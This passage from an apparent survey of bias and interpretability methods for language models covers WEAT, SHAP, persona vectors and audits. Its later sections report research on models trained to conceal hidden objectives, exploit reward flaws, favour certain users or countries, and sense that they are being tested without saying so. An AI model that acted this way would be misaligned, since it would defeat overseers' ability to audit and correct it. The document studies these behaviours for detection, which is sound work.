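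Even when WEAT correlates highly with biased behaviour, a WEAT score of 0 does not show that a system is unbiased. When WEAT was 0, the coreference system still did better on stereotypical sentences by about 0.1 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. An auditor who relied on WEAT would have missed this bias, and Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT.

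Hate speech is harder to predict because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. WEAT compares words one at a time, and a coreference system choosing between "physician" and "secretary" does roughly the same, but a hate-speech detector has to judge the whole tweet.

The weak correlations for hate speech may still contain a signal. If the vectors link words typical of African American tweets with hateful words, the detector should flag more of those tweets as hateful. It would catch more of the real hate speech among them (higher recall) but also raise more false alarms (lower precision). Katô and Miyao used this reasoning to predict the signs of the correlations for precision and recall, and made corresponding predictions for gender. All eight correlations had the predicted sign, although only one was statistically significant. The eight are not independent, since precision and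 recall tend to move in opposite directions, but the pattern is consistent with a real effect too small to be useful for prediction.

### Association without unequal performance

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) argues that the two kinds of measure concern different things, which would make it less surprising that they correlate strongly in one task and weakly in another. Association bias is a systematic bias in how a model encodes words for social groups. Empirical fairness, which most of the behaviour-level measures above assess, means that a system performs equally well for each group. The paper argues that either can change without the other, that reducing association bias can make performance less equal, and that making performance more equal can introduce association bias.

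Suppose a firm screens job applicants with a language model, and qualified women describe their achievements more modestly than equally qualified men do, which lowers their scores by 0.4 on average. A model whose vectors place women's and men's names equally close to words for competence will then overlook more qualified women than qualified men. A second model places women's names closer to those words, which adds 0.4 to women's scores. An association test would find bias only in the second model, even though it recognises qualified women and men equally often. If the firm removed the association, that model would also start to overlook more qualified women.

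The argument shows that neither property guarantees the other. They could still be correlated in real systems, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height does not determine weight. The paper also found no obvious correlation between standard measures of the two properties in language models, but the coreference results show that a close match between words and task can produce one.

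*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* recommends working on fairness directly, but still describes reducing biased associations as useful for preventing poor inferences and stereotyped text. This suggests that association measures may predict stereotyped answers better than they predict unequal accuracy.

### Asking a model for its associations

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied stereotyped answers in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. All eight were aligned, meaning developers had trained them further on human feedback to make their answers more acceptable. The vectors of commercial models such as GPT-4 are not public, so the researchers used a prompt instead of comparing vectors.

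Standard tests had found little bias in GPT-4. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Its answers to 70 yes-or-no decision problems barely varied with the person's gender, race or age.

In the LLM Word Association Test, the prompt contains two names or group words and a shuffled list of other words, and the model has to write one of the two after each word on the list. For "Julia" and "Ben" with words about home and work, the score is

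$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia, home})}{N(\text{Julia, home}) + N(\text{Julia, work})} + \frac{N(\text{Ben, work})}{N(\text{Ben, home}) + N(\text{Ben, work})} - 1,$$

where $N$ counts the words of each kind that the model gave to each name. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. Suppose there are seven words of each kind, and "Julia" gets five home words and one work word. "Ben" then gets two home words and six work words, and the score is 5/6 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.58.

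Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Larger models tended to score higher. In the main round of tests, the average score was 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

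The LLM Relative Decision Test measures whether similar stereotypes appear in decisions. For instance, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. Again, the models showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although they refused to answer in about a fifth of cases.

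Bai and colleagues found less bias when they asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 mostly agreed that women should study science. But it still said yes more often to giving an unfavourable task to someone from a marginalised group than to someone from another group, scoring 0.85 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 means it always said yes.

### How well the associations predicted decisions

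To test prediction, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the word association task and then the decision task in response to a single prompt. They also calculated WEAT scores for the same words with text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI embedding model. Their supplement gives the following correlations with GPT-4's decisions.

| Predictor | Individual prompts | Averages for each stereotype |
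|---|---|---|
| Prompted word associations | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| WEAT on OpenAI's vectors | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Prompted associations and vectors both predicted decisions better than chance, and prompted associations were more accurate. Averages give higher correlations because random variation between prompts partly cancels out. They are useful for finding out which stereotypes to worry about, while the left column is useful for predicting a single decision.

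In a logistic regression on 617 responses, a one-unit rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. (Bai and colleagues describe this as an increase in the chance of such a decision, which is not the same as the odds.) Based on the coefficients in their supplement, GPT-4 still had an estimated 61% probability of making a stereotyped decision at a score of 0, where its word associations were perfectly balanced. At a score of 1, the estimated probability was 81%.

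The comparison also favours prompted associations in two ways. The vectors came from a different model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how similar its training was to GPT-4's. GPT-4 also had its own list of word associations in its input when it made the decision. If it had just paired "Julia" with "wedding", it may have made a decision to match. Asking for the associations and the decisions in separate conversations would remove this influence.

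Bai and colleagues partly avoided the first problem by repeating the analysis with Llama 3 8B, an open model whose vectors they could read. Of 210 responses, 133 were usable. Prompted associations again predicted decisions, but WEAT scores from the last layer did not (p = 0.68). Removing the directions shared by most vectors, a remedy for anisotropy, did not help (p = 0.33).

Middle layers looked more promising. When the researchers averaged the results for each stereotype, WEAT scores at layer 13 correlated at 0.73 with the prompted word associations, compared with 0.30 at the last layer. However, layer 13 was the best of 32 layers, so some of its advantage may be luck. The result also doesn't show whether layer 13 scores predict biased decisions, because the reported tests on decisions used only the last layer.

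Both prompt-based tests measure behaviour, so their correlation shows that one kind of output predicts another. The tests also used the same groups and attribute words. Bai and colleagues therefore call the correlation mainly a "sanity check" and leave open whether word associations predict other kinds of decisions. Their results, like the coreference results, suggest that a measure predicts behaviour better the more closely it resembles that behaviour.

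### Relative continuation probabilities

A newer measure lies between vectors and generated text. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, published in July, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Their program inserts a target word into a neutral prompt, such as "These words are associated: sunrise and", and reads off the model's raw score $z$ for each attribute word. It then applies softmax to the attribute words alone:

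$$p(v_i, t) = \frac{e^{z(v_i, t)}}{\sum_j e^{z(v_j, t)}},$$

where $t$ is the target word and the sum covers all the attribute words. A target word's pleasantness is the average $p$ of the pleasant words minus the average $p$ of the unpleasant ones.

Normalisation matters because some targets make every word on the list more likely. Suppose the list contains only "happy" and "agony". Their raw probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.0001 after "holiday", and 0.004 and 0.003 after "meeting". Without normalisation, "meeting" would count as more pleasant, because its difference is larger (0.001 against 0.0003). After normalisation, the differences are 0.6 for "holiday" and 0.14 for "meeting", so "holiday" counts as more pleasant. For GPT-2, normalising raised the correlation with people's ratings of words from 0.02 to 0.85 with one prompt, and from −0.37 to 0.79 with another.

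To test whether the measure predicts generated text, Hodel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat version of Mistral 7B, to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five. These ratings correlated with the measure at 0.73. On film reviews, the measure agreed with the ordinary Mistral 7B's sentiment labels with an F1 score of 0.74, where random guessing would give 0.5.

These figures are higher than most in the earlier studies, but the task is also easier because the measure and the rating both concern the pleasantness of the same word in the same model. People's ratings of the words predicted Mistral's ratings even better, with a correlation of 0.89, so a researcher could have predicted them more accurately without looking inside the model. Hodel and colleagues also chose their prompt wording by testing variants on GPT-2 with the same kinds of word lists they later used for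 validation, which may have raised the results somewhat.

A larger gap is that the words and reviews in these tests mostly had nothing to do with social groups. The measure found all ten of the original WEAT associations in each model, including those about gender and race. But all ten tests were expected to show an association, so a measure that always found one would also have scored perfectly. Hodel and colleagues also did not compare those results with any decisions about people. It is therefore still unknown whether the measure predicts discrimination or works in models more recent than Mistral-7B.

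### Job postings and recommendations

The newest study, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), applies an association test to recruitment. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used a language model to help write 40 job postings, half with words about dominance and achievement, such as "competitive", and half with words about cooperation, such as "supportive". Six open chat models, acting as recruiters, then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to candidates who differed only in gender.

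| Candidate | "Competitive" postings | "Supportive" postings |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two kinds of posting was statistically significant for women but not for men. Most of the gender gap came from the "supportive" jobs, which the models recommended more strongly to women.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi then ran WEAT with the postings as target texts and male and female terms as attributes. The "competitive" postings lay closer to the male terms, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. They present this as confirming the recruiters' behaviour at the level of representations, but they call the evidence indirect, and the vectors came from two separate embedding models, not from the six models that made the recommendations. The result supports the claim that, in those two embedding models, the postings differ in how closely their language is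 associated with men and women, but it does not show that the recruiting models represent the postings in the same way or that such a representation caused their ratings.

Two other results from the same study are hard to reconcile with the idea that WEAT predicts behaviour. Job titles alone had effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, among the largest in the study. But when the recruiting models received only the titles, the kind of posting made no significant difference to their ratings. When they received only the descriptions, the effect for women returned, even though the effect size in one of the embedding models was lower for descriptions, at 1.01.

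The effect also disappeared when the same chat models played a female job seeker and rated their own interest, with averages of 8.35 for the "competitive" postings and 8.47 for the "supportive" ones. The postings, and therefore their WEAT scores, were the same in both roles, so the scores could not have predicted the difference in the models' behaviour. A more direct test would use vectors from the recruiting models themselves and check whether postings more strongly associated with men get lower ratings for women relative to men.

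## Why these methods struggle to explain a model's dispositions

Even exact Shapley values and a reliable association test would leave out much of what a model tends to do, because of what the two methods calculate. Better baselines, larger samples and closely matched word lists would fix many of the other problems with SHAP and association tests.

### A lean that affects every input

Suppose a developer retrains the sentiment model from the "not good" example, and the new version scores every text 2 points higher, including the empty one.

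| Text | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 4 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The new model treats "not good" as mild praise. Its SHAP scores are nevertheless the same as before, −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". This follows from the Shapley formula, which uses only differences between values. If $v'(S) = v(S) + c$ for every set $S$, then

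$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) + c\bigr] - \bigl[v(S) + c\bigr] = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

The constant cancels in every term, so it adds nothing to any token's score. Completeness still holds because the constant also raises the output for the empty text, and the difference between the two outputs is still 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Integrated Gradients scores don't change either, because adding a constant doesn't change any slope.

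Refusing too readily can be a disposition of this kind. Suppose a chatbot has a 27% probability of refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen program (log-odds of −1). A new version adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal for every request, which raises this probability to 73%. SHAP gives "kill" the same score in both versions. A developer who sees a refusal and a high score for "kill" might retrain the model on that word, even though the whole increase came from a general reluctance to help.

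SHAP's explanation includes the baseline output, which is the constant $\phi_0$ in Lundberg and Lee's additive model. Here $\phi_0$ rises by 2, so comparing the two versions shows the lean. If the baseline is a sample of real requests, $\phi_0$ is a good measure of the lean, because it is the model's average log-odds of refusing them. But the developer gets that number by running the model on the requests and averaging, without any attribution, and it doesn't explain where the reluctance comes from.

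SHAP misses only the part of a lean that all inputs share on the chosen scale, and few real leans are perfectly uniform. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to a model's internal vectors. If this happens just before a linear final step, the output shifts by the same amount for every text, and SHAP misses the shift. If it happens earlier, later non-linear steps make the shift vary from text to text, and the SHAP scores change somewhat. The scale matters because adding 2 to the log-odds for every text changes the probabilities by different amounts.

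WEAT misses shared leans too, because they cancel when it subtracts one target set's associations from the other's.

### Averaging scores over many applications

The obvious way to get from single predictions to a tendency is to average the scores. Suppose the screening model receives equal numbers of applications for two jobs, and positive scores push towards rejection. Suppose also that its scores for three names depend on the job as follows.

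| Name | Engineering | Nursing | Average score | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ben | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Robin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Julia" looks like "Robin", a name the model ignores, when scores are averaged, and like "Ben", a name that always helps, when absolute scores are averaged. Neither average shows that the model steers Julia away from engineering and towards nursing. Averaging SHAP scores similarly hid the direction of effects in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on GPT-2.

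Instead of reducing the scores to one number, an analyst can plot all of them or average them separately for each job. This reveals the pattern if the analyst knows which division matters. But applications also differ in age, education, location and style, and 20 such characteristics form 190 pairs. An analyst who searches all the pairs will find some patterns that arose by chance, so any discovery needs a fresh test.

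Separate averages can still understate the effect. If the +0.4 for "Julia" is half of a +0.8 interaction between the name and the word "engineer", removing the name would lower the log-odds by the full 0.8.

### Dispositions that no word carries

A sycophantic model shifts its answers towards the user's opinion, so it can favour opposite answers in different conversations. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a tax reform was a mistake. The log-odds of "yes" are 0.2 if the user gives no opinion, 1.7 if the user calls the reform a mistake, and −1.3 if the user calls it a success. If SHAP treats the user's opinion as a single feature, that opinion's score is +1.5 in the second conversation and −1.5 in the third. These scores average to zero, although the model moved towards the user's view both times. Scores for individual words are even harder to combine, because users express their opinions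 in different words on every topic.

Choosing a better output solves this problem. If the value function is the log-odds that the model agrees with the user, the opinion scores +1.5 in both conversations, and their average is a sensible measure of sycophancy. However, the developer must already suspect sycophancy to define the output this way. And because the opinion is the only player, its Shapley value is the output with the opinion minus the output without it, so SHAP gives no more information than comparing the two runs.

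An association test uses less information than SHAP because it examines only a fixed set of word vectors. It could measure whether the vector for "user" lies closer to "right" than to "wrong", but it cannot show whether the model's answers follow each user's opinion.

Other dispositions have the same structure. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, a change that no single reply can show.

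### Cues that nobody thought to test

SHAP can score only what is in the chosen inputs, and WEAT can test only the words on its lists. If the screening model marks down graduates of one small college, and the college isn't in the test applications or the word lists, neither method will find the problem.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a related case in image models. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images, and they ask whether an explanation could alert her. They tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if, when the cue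 was added to other images, the model assigned more than 85% of them to that class.

The study tested four attribution methods based on gradients, including Integrated Gradients but not SHAP. For hand X-rays with the tag, it compared each method's heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Heat maps for models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, so the methods could confirm a visible cue. But heat maps for models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, which could cause a false alarm. No method reliably identified the blurred background.

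Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation | Participants not told about possible cues | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
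| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but the median participant rejected the classifier in only one condition. In that condition, participants knew about the possible cues and saw a method that tests concepts the user chooses in advance.

Explanations can sometimes reveal unknown cues, contrary to the earlier conclusion, as Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained 100 image models that relied on a cue and 100 that did not, then used explanations from 140 of them to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. With heat maps of simple shapes from the other 60 models, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. When images of the affected class did not contain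 the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

The heat maps therefore contained evidence of the cue, though often in a form people could not see. An auditor with one suspicious model could not easily use this evidence, because the classifier had learned from 140 similar models whose cues were known. A stray college name in a text may be easier to notice than a blurred background, so these results may be too pessimistic for language models.

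Researchers can rely less on word lists by finding associations in text the model writes. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) asked three language models for short stories about characters of different genders, races and religions in 87 locations, such as a school. Each model wrote more than 29,000 stories about pairs of characters under each type of prompt. Instead of using a predefined list of traits, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-32B, list the traits that the stories gave each character. A program then kept the traits whose frequency differed significantly between groups. The results included links between Black characters and "successful entrepreneur", and between Asian characters and "struggles to communicate".

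The program also calculates how distinctive a trait $Y$ is for a group $A$:

$$S(Y, A) = \frac{n_A(Y) - \min_B n_B(Y)}{N_A},$$

where $n_A(Y)$ is the number of trait lists for group $A$ that contain $Y$, $N_A$ is the total number of lists for $A$, and $B$ runs over the other groups. Because the formula subtracts the lowest count among those groups, a trait can count as distinctive for one group even if it is more common in another. Pan and colleagues also had to choose which identities and locations to vary, so their method would not find a bias against graduates of one college unless someone thought to include colleges.

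### Bias audits that use attribution

Despite these problems, two studies have used attribution to investigate bias across many inputs. Gamboa and Lee (2024), in *A Novel Interpretability Metric for Explaining Bias in Language Models*, worked with pairs of sentences such as "Women are too emotional to be good scientists" and the same sentence about men. They hide one shared word at a time and check which version makes the model better at predicting it. The score of a shared word $u$ is

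$$b(u) = d(P_{\text{more}}, G) - d(P_{\text{less}}, G).$$

Here $P_{\text{more}}$ and $P_{\text{less}}$ are the model's predictions for the hidden word in the more and the less stereotyped sentence, and $G$ gives the correct word a probability of 1. The distance $d$ runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. If the model gives "emotional" a probability of 0.9 in the sentence about women and 0.6 in the one about men, the distances are about 0.23 and 0.49. The score is −0.26, and a negative score means the word fits the more stereotyped sentence better.

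Gamboa and Lee applied this to 231 sentence pairs about gender and sexual orientation and seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and three models for Southeast Asian languages. The models preferred the more stereotyped sentence in 58% to 68% of the pairs, while an unbiased model would prefer it in 50%. Words about crime and intimate relationships often had negative scores. In ALBERT, a relative of BERT, 70% of the words about crime had negative scores.

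The overall preference is better evidence than the scores for single words. In one model, the scores for the sentence about scientists were −0.058 for "emotional" and −0.048 for "to", a word with no obvious connection with gender. The results for word categories are also uncertain, because Gamboa and Lee discuss the highest of many percentages, and a category could contain as few as 30 words.

In the second study, *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used SHAP itself to audit five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They collected 1,000 hostile or stereotyped sentences with the group's name removed, such as "… control the world". Mistral filled such gaps when asked directly, but Llama 3 and Gemma 2 did not. They therefore used SHAP to measure how much the descriptive words raised the model's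 score for each of 10 or 20 groups. They averaged the result over the words, converted it to shares that sum to one across the groups, and averaged the shares over the sentences.

Jews were among the three groups with the highest shares in four of the five models. Llama 3 had the most even shares, and the five models ranked in the same order on two separate sets of sentences. Gemma 2 scored higher than the older Gemma for bias against Jews and Muslims.

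This audit doesn't actually need Shapley values. If $D$ is the set of descriptive words and $f_g(S)$ is the model's score for group $g$ when only the words in $S$ are visible, completeness implies that the average over the words is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} \phi_j(g) = \frac{f_g(D) - f_g(\varnothing)}{|D|}.$$

Running the model once with the description and once without it, then subtracting, would give the same result. The subtraction is useful because a group that the model names often in any sentence does not score higher for that reason. But it also prevents the audit from detecting a tendency to name that group regardless of the description.

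A high share might also reflect knowledge instead of hostility. As a check, Dutta and colleagues used the word "Holocaust" and, as expected, Jews got the highest score. A model could similarly have learned that antisemites accuse Jews of controlling the world and still be no more likely to treat Jewish users badly. The audit did not test how the models treat people.

The ranking of groups is less certain than the paper's mathematical guarantee might suggest. For 100 sentences and ten groups, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that each group's average share is within 0.17 of the true value. That margin is larger than the 0.10 share an unbiased model would give each group. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the formula covers the worst case.

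### Changing one thing at a time

Both audits get their evidence of bias from comparisons. One compares two sentences, and the other compares results with and without a description. A firm can make such comparisons directly, using pairs of applications that differ only in the name. The differences in output are signed, so the firm can average them separately for engineering and nursing. To test for sycophancy, it would change the user's stated opinion instead of the name.

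This method also measures uncertainty about the claimed difference itself. Suppose women's log-odds of rejection are 0.2 higher than men's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 across paired applications. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.04 to 0.36 with 100 randomly chosen pairs, and about 0.12 to 0.28 with 400. Such comparisons can find biases that a model's own statements don't reveal, as Bai and colleagues' decision tests did in GPT-4.

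Swapping names also has weaknesses. A name may suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as gender, so the firm should use many names. A bias that affects both copies equally cancels out, as it does in SHAP, so the firm also has to compare the overall rejection rate with some standard, such as experienced recruiters' decisions. Finally, a swap measures an effect without showing how the network produces it.

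### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method that looks for a disposition inside the network. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers

1. write one instruction that encourages the trait and one that discourages it;
2. let the model answer the same questions under both instructions;
3. average the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer;
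4. subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for those with it.

In symbols, for one layer of the network,

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x),$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of answers and $h(x)$ is the average internal vector of answer $x$. To avoid using answers that ignored the instructions, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in a small open model, had another model rate every answer from 0 to 100. It kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one less.

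Like WEAT, this method compares average vectors, but it takes them from whole answers that display the behaviour instead of from single words. Researchers can also test the result by adding a multiple of $v$ to the internal vectors while the model writes and checking whether the trait becomes stronger. Adding the same vector at every step is close to the uniform lean that SHAP cannot attribute to any token. According to *Where is the Mind?*, persona vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. In one example, a model fine-tuned only to delete files then gave malicious answers to general questions.

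*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 53 traits. Zeng and colleagues extracted persona vectors from Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and a judge model rated how strongly each trait appeared in the answers, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added little. They called it steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points, and intractable if steering had little effect or they could not extract a usable vector.

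| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Steering had its largest effects on exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged ten of 17 traits undesirable in a clinician, and none of those ten was natural in either model.

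Only the score without steering describes how the model normally behaves, and it comes from rating ordinary answers without using a vector. These labels are easy to misread as a list of dispositions. For example, calling sycophancy steerable means that the model becomes more sycophantic when someone changes its internal vectors, which doesn't show that it flatters its users now. Researchers can learn more from the vector if they also measure how far the model's internal vectors move along it in normal use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists such monitoring among the uses of the method.

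Failing to find a vector for a trait is not evidence that the model lacks the trait. Zeng and colleagues could not extract a vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the answers the method needs when its instructions contained "evil". But a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model worked on the original.

The ratings are another source of uncertainty. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, rated its own answers as well as Qwen's. Zeng and colleagues compared its ratings with GPT-4.1 mini's on three traits in a third model and found similar curves. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns that a judge may systematically prefer certain ways of expressing a trait. The method also requires someone to name the trait first, so it is not designed to find dispositions that nobody has thought of.

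### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The most direct way to test whether a method can find an unknown disposition is to plant one in a model and hide it from the auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Such a test is hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards.

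In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including deferring to users who are wrong and subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained two versions of the model on sample conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all four not to confess to it.

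The auditor chatted with each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if at least one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, and the table gives the success rates for some of them.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many chats in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
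| Many replies whose first words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another model wrote varied prompts for the target model to complete. This partly addresses the problem of choosing inputs in advance. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers had to write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. No tool that reads the model's internal vectors helped.

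Internal tools helped in some cases. Using chat alone, the auditor found a model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 audits, compared with eight when it used features from a sparse autoencoder. But it found the same behaviour in 15 audits by supplying the first words of replies. On average, the internal tools improved results only for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

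Useful evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right answer. Summaries of test conversations with one model directly described its planted behaviour, growing enthusiasm, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. A more capable auditor might do better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model. None of the toolsets included SHAP or an association test, so AuditBench doesn't show how much either would help.

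### Translating internal activity into text

Audits that rely on outputs will become harder if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also needs to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

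One of the team's approaches translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an internal vector into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

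Unlike a persona vector, this method needs no list of traits. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with these descriptions did better than auditors without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

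Because the two copies are trained together and rewarded for accurate reconstruction, they could come to use some words in a way that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Each description also covers only one vector at one moment, so it is as local as a SHAP score, and researchers still need many inputs to establish a tendency. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
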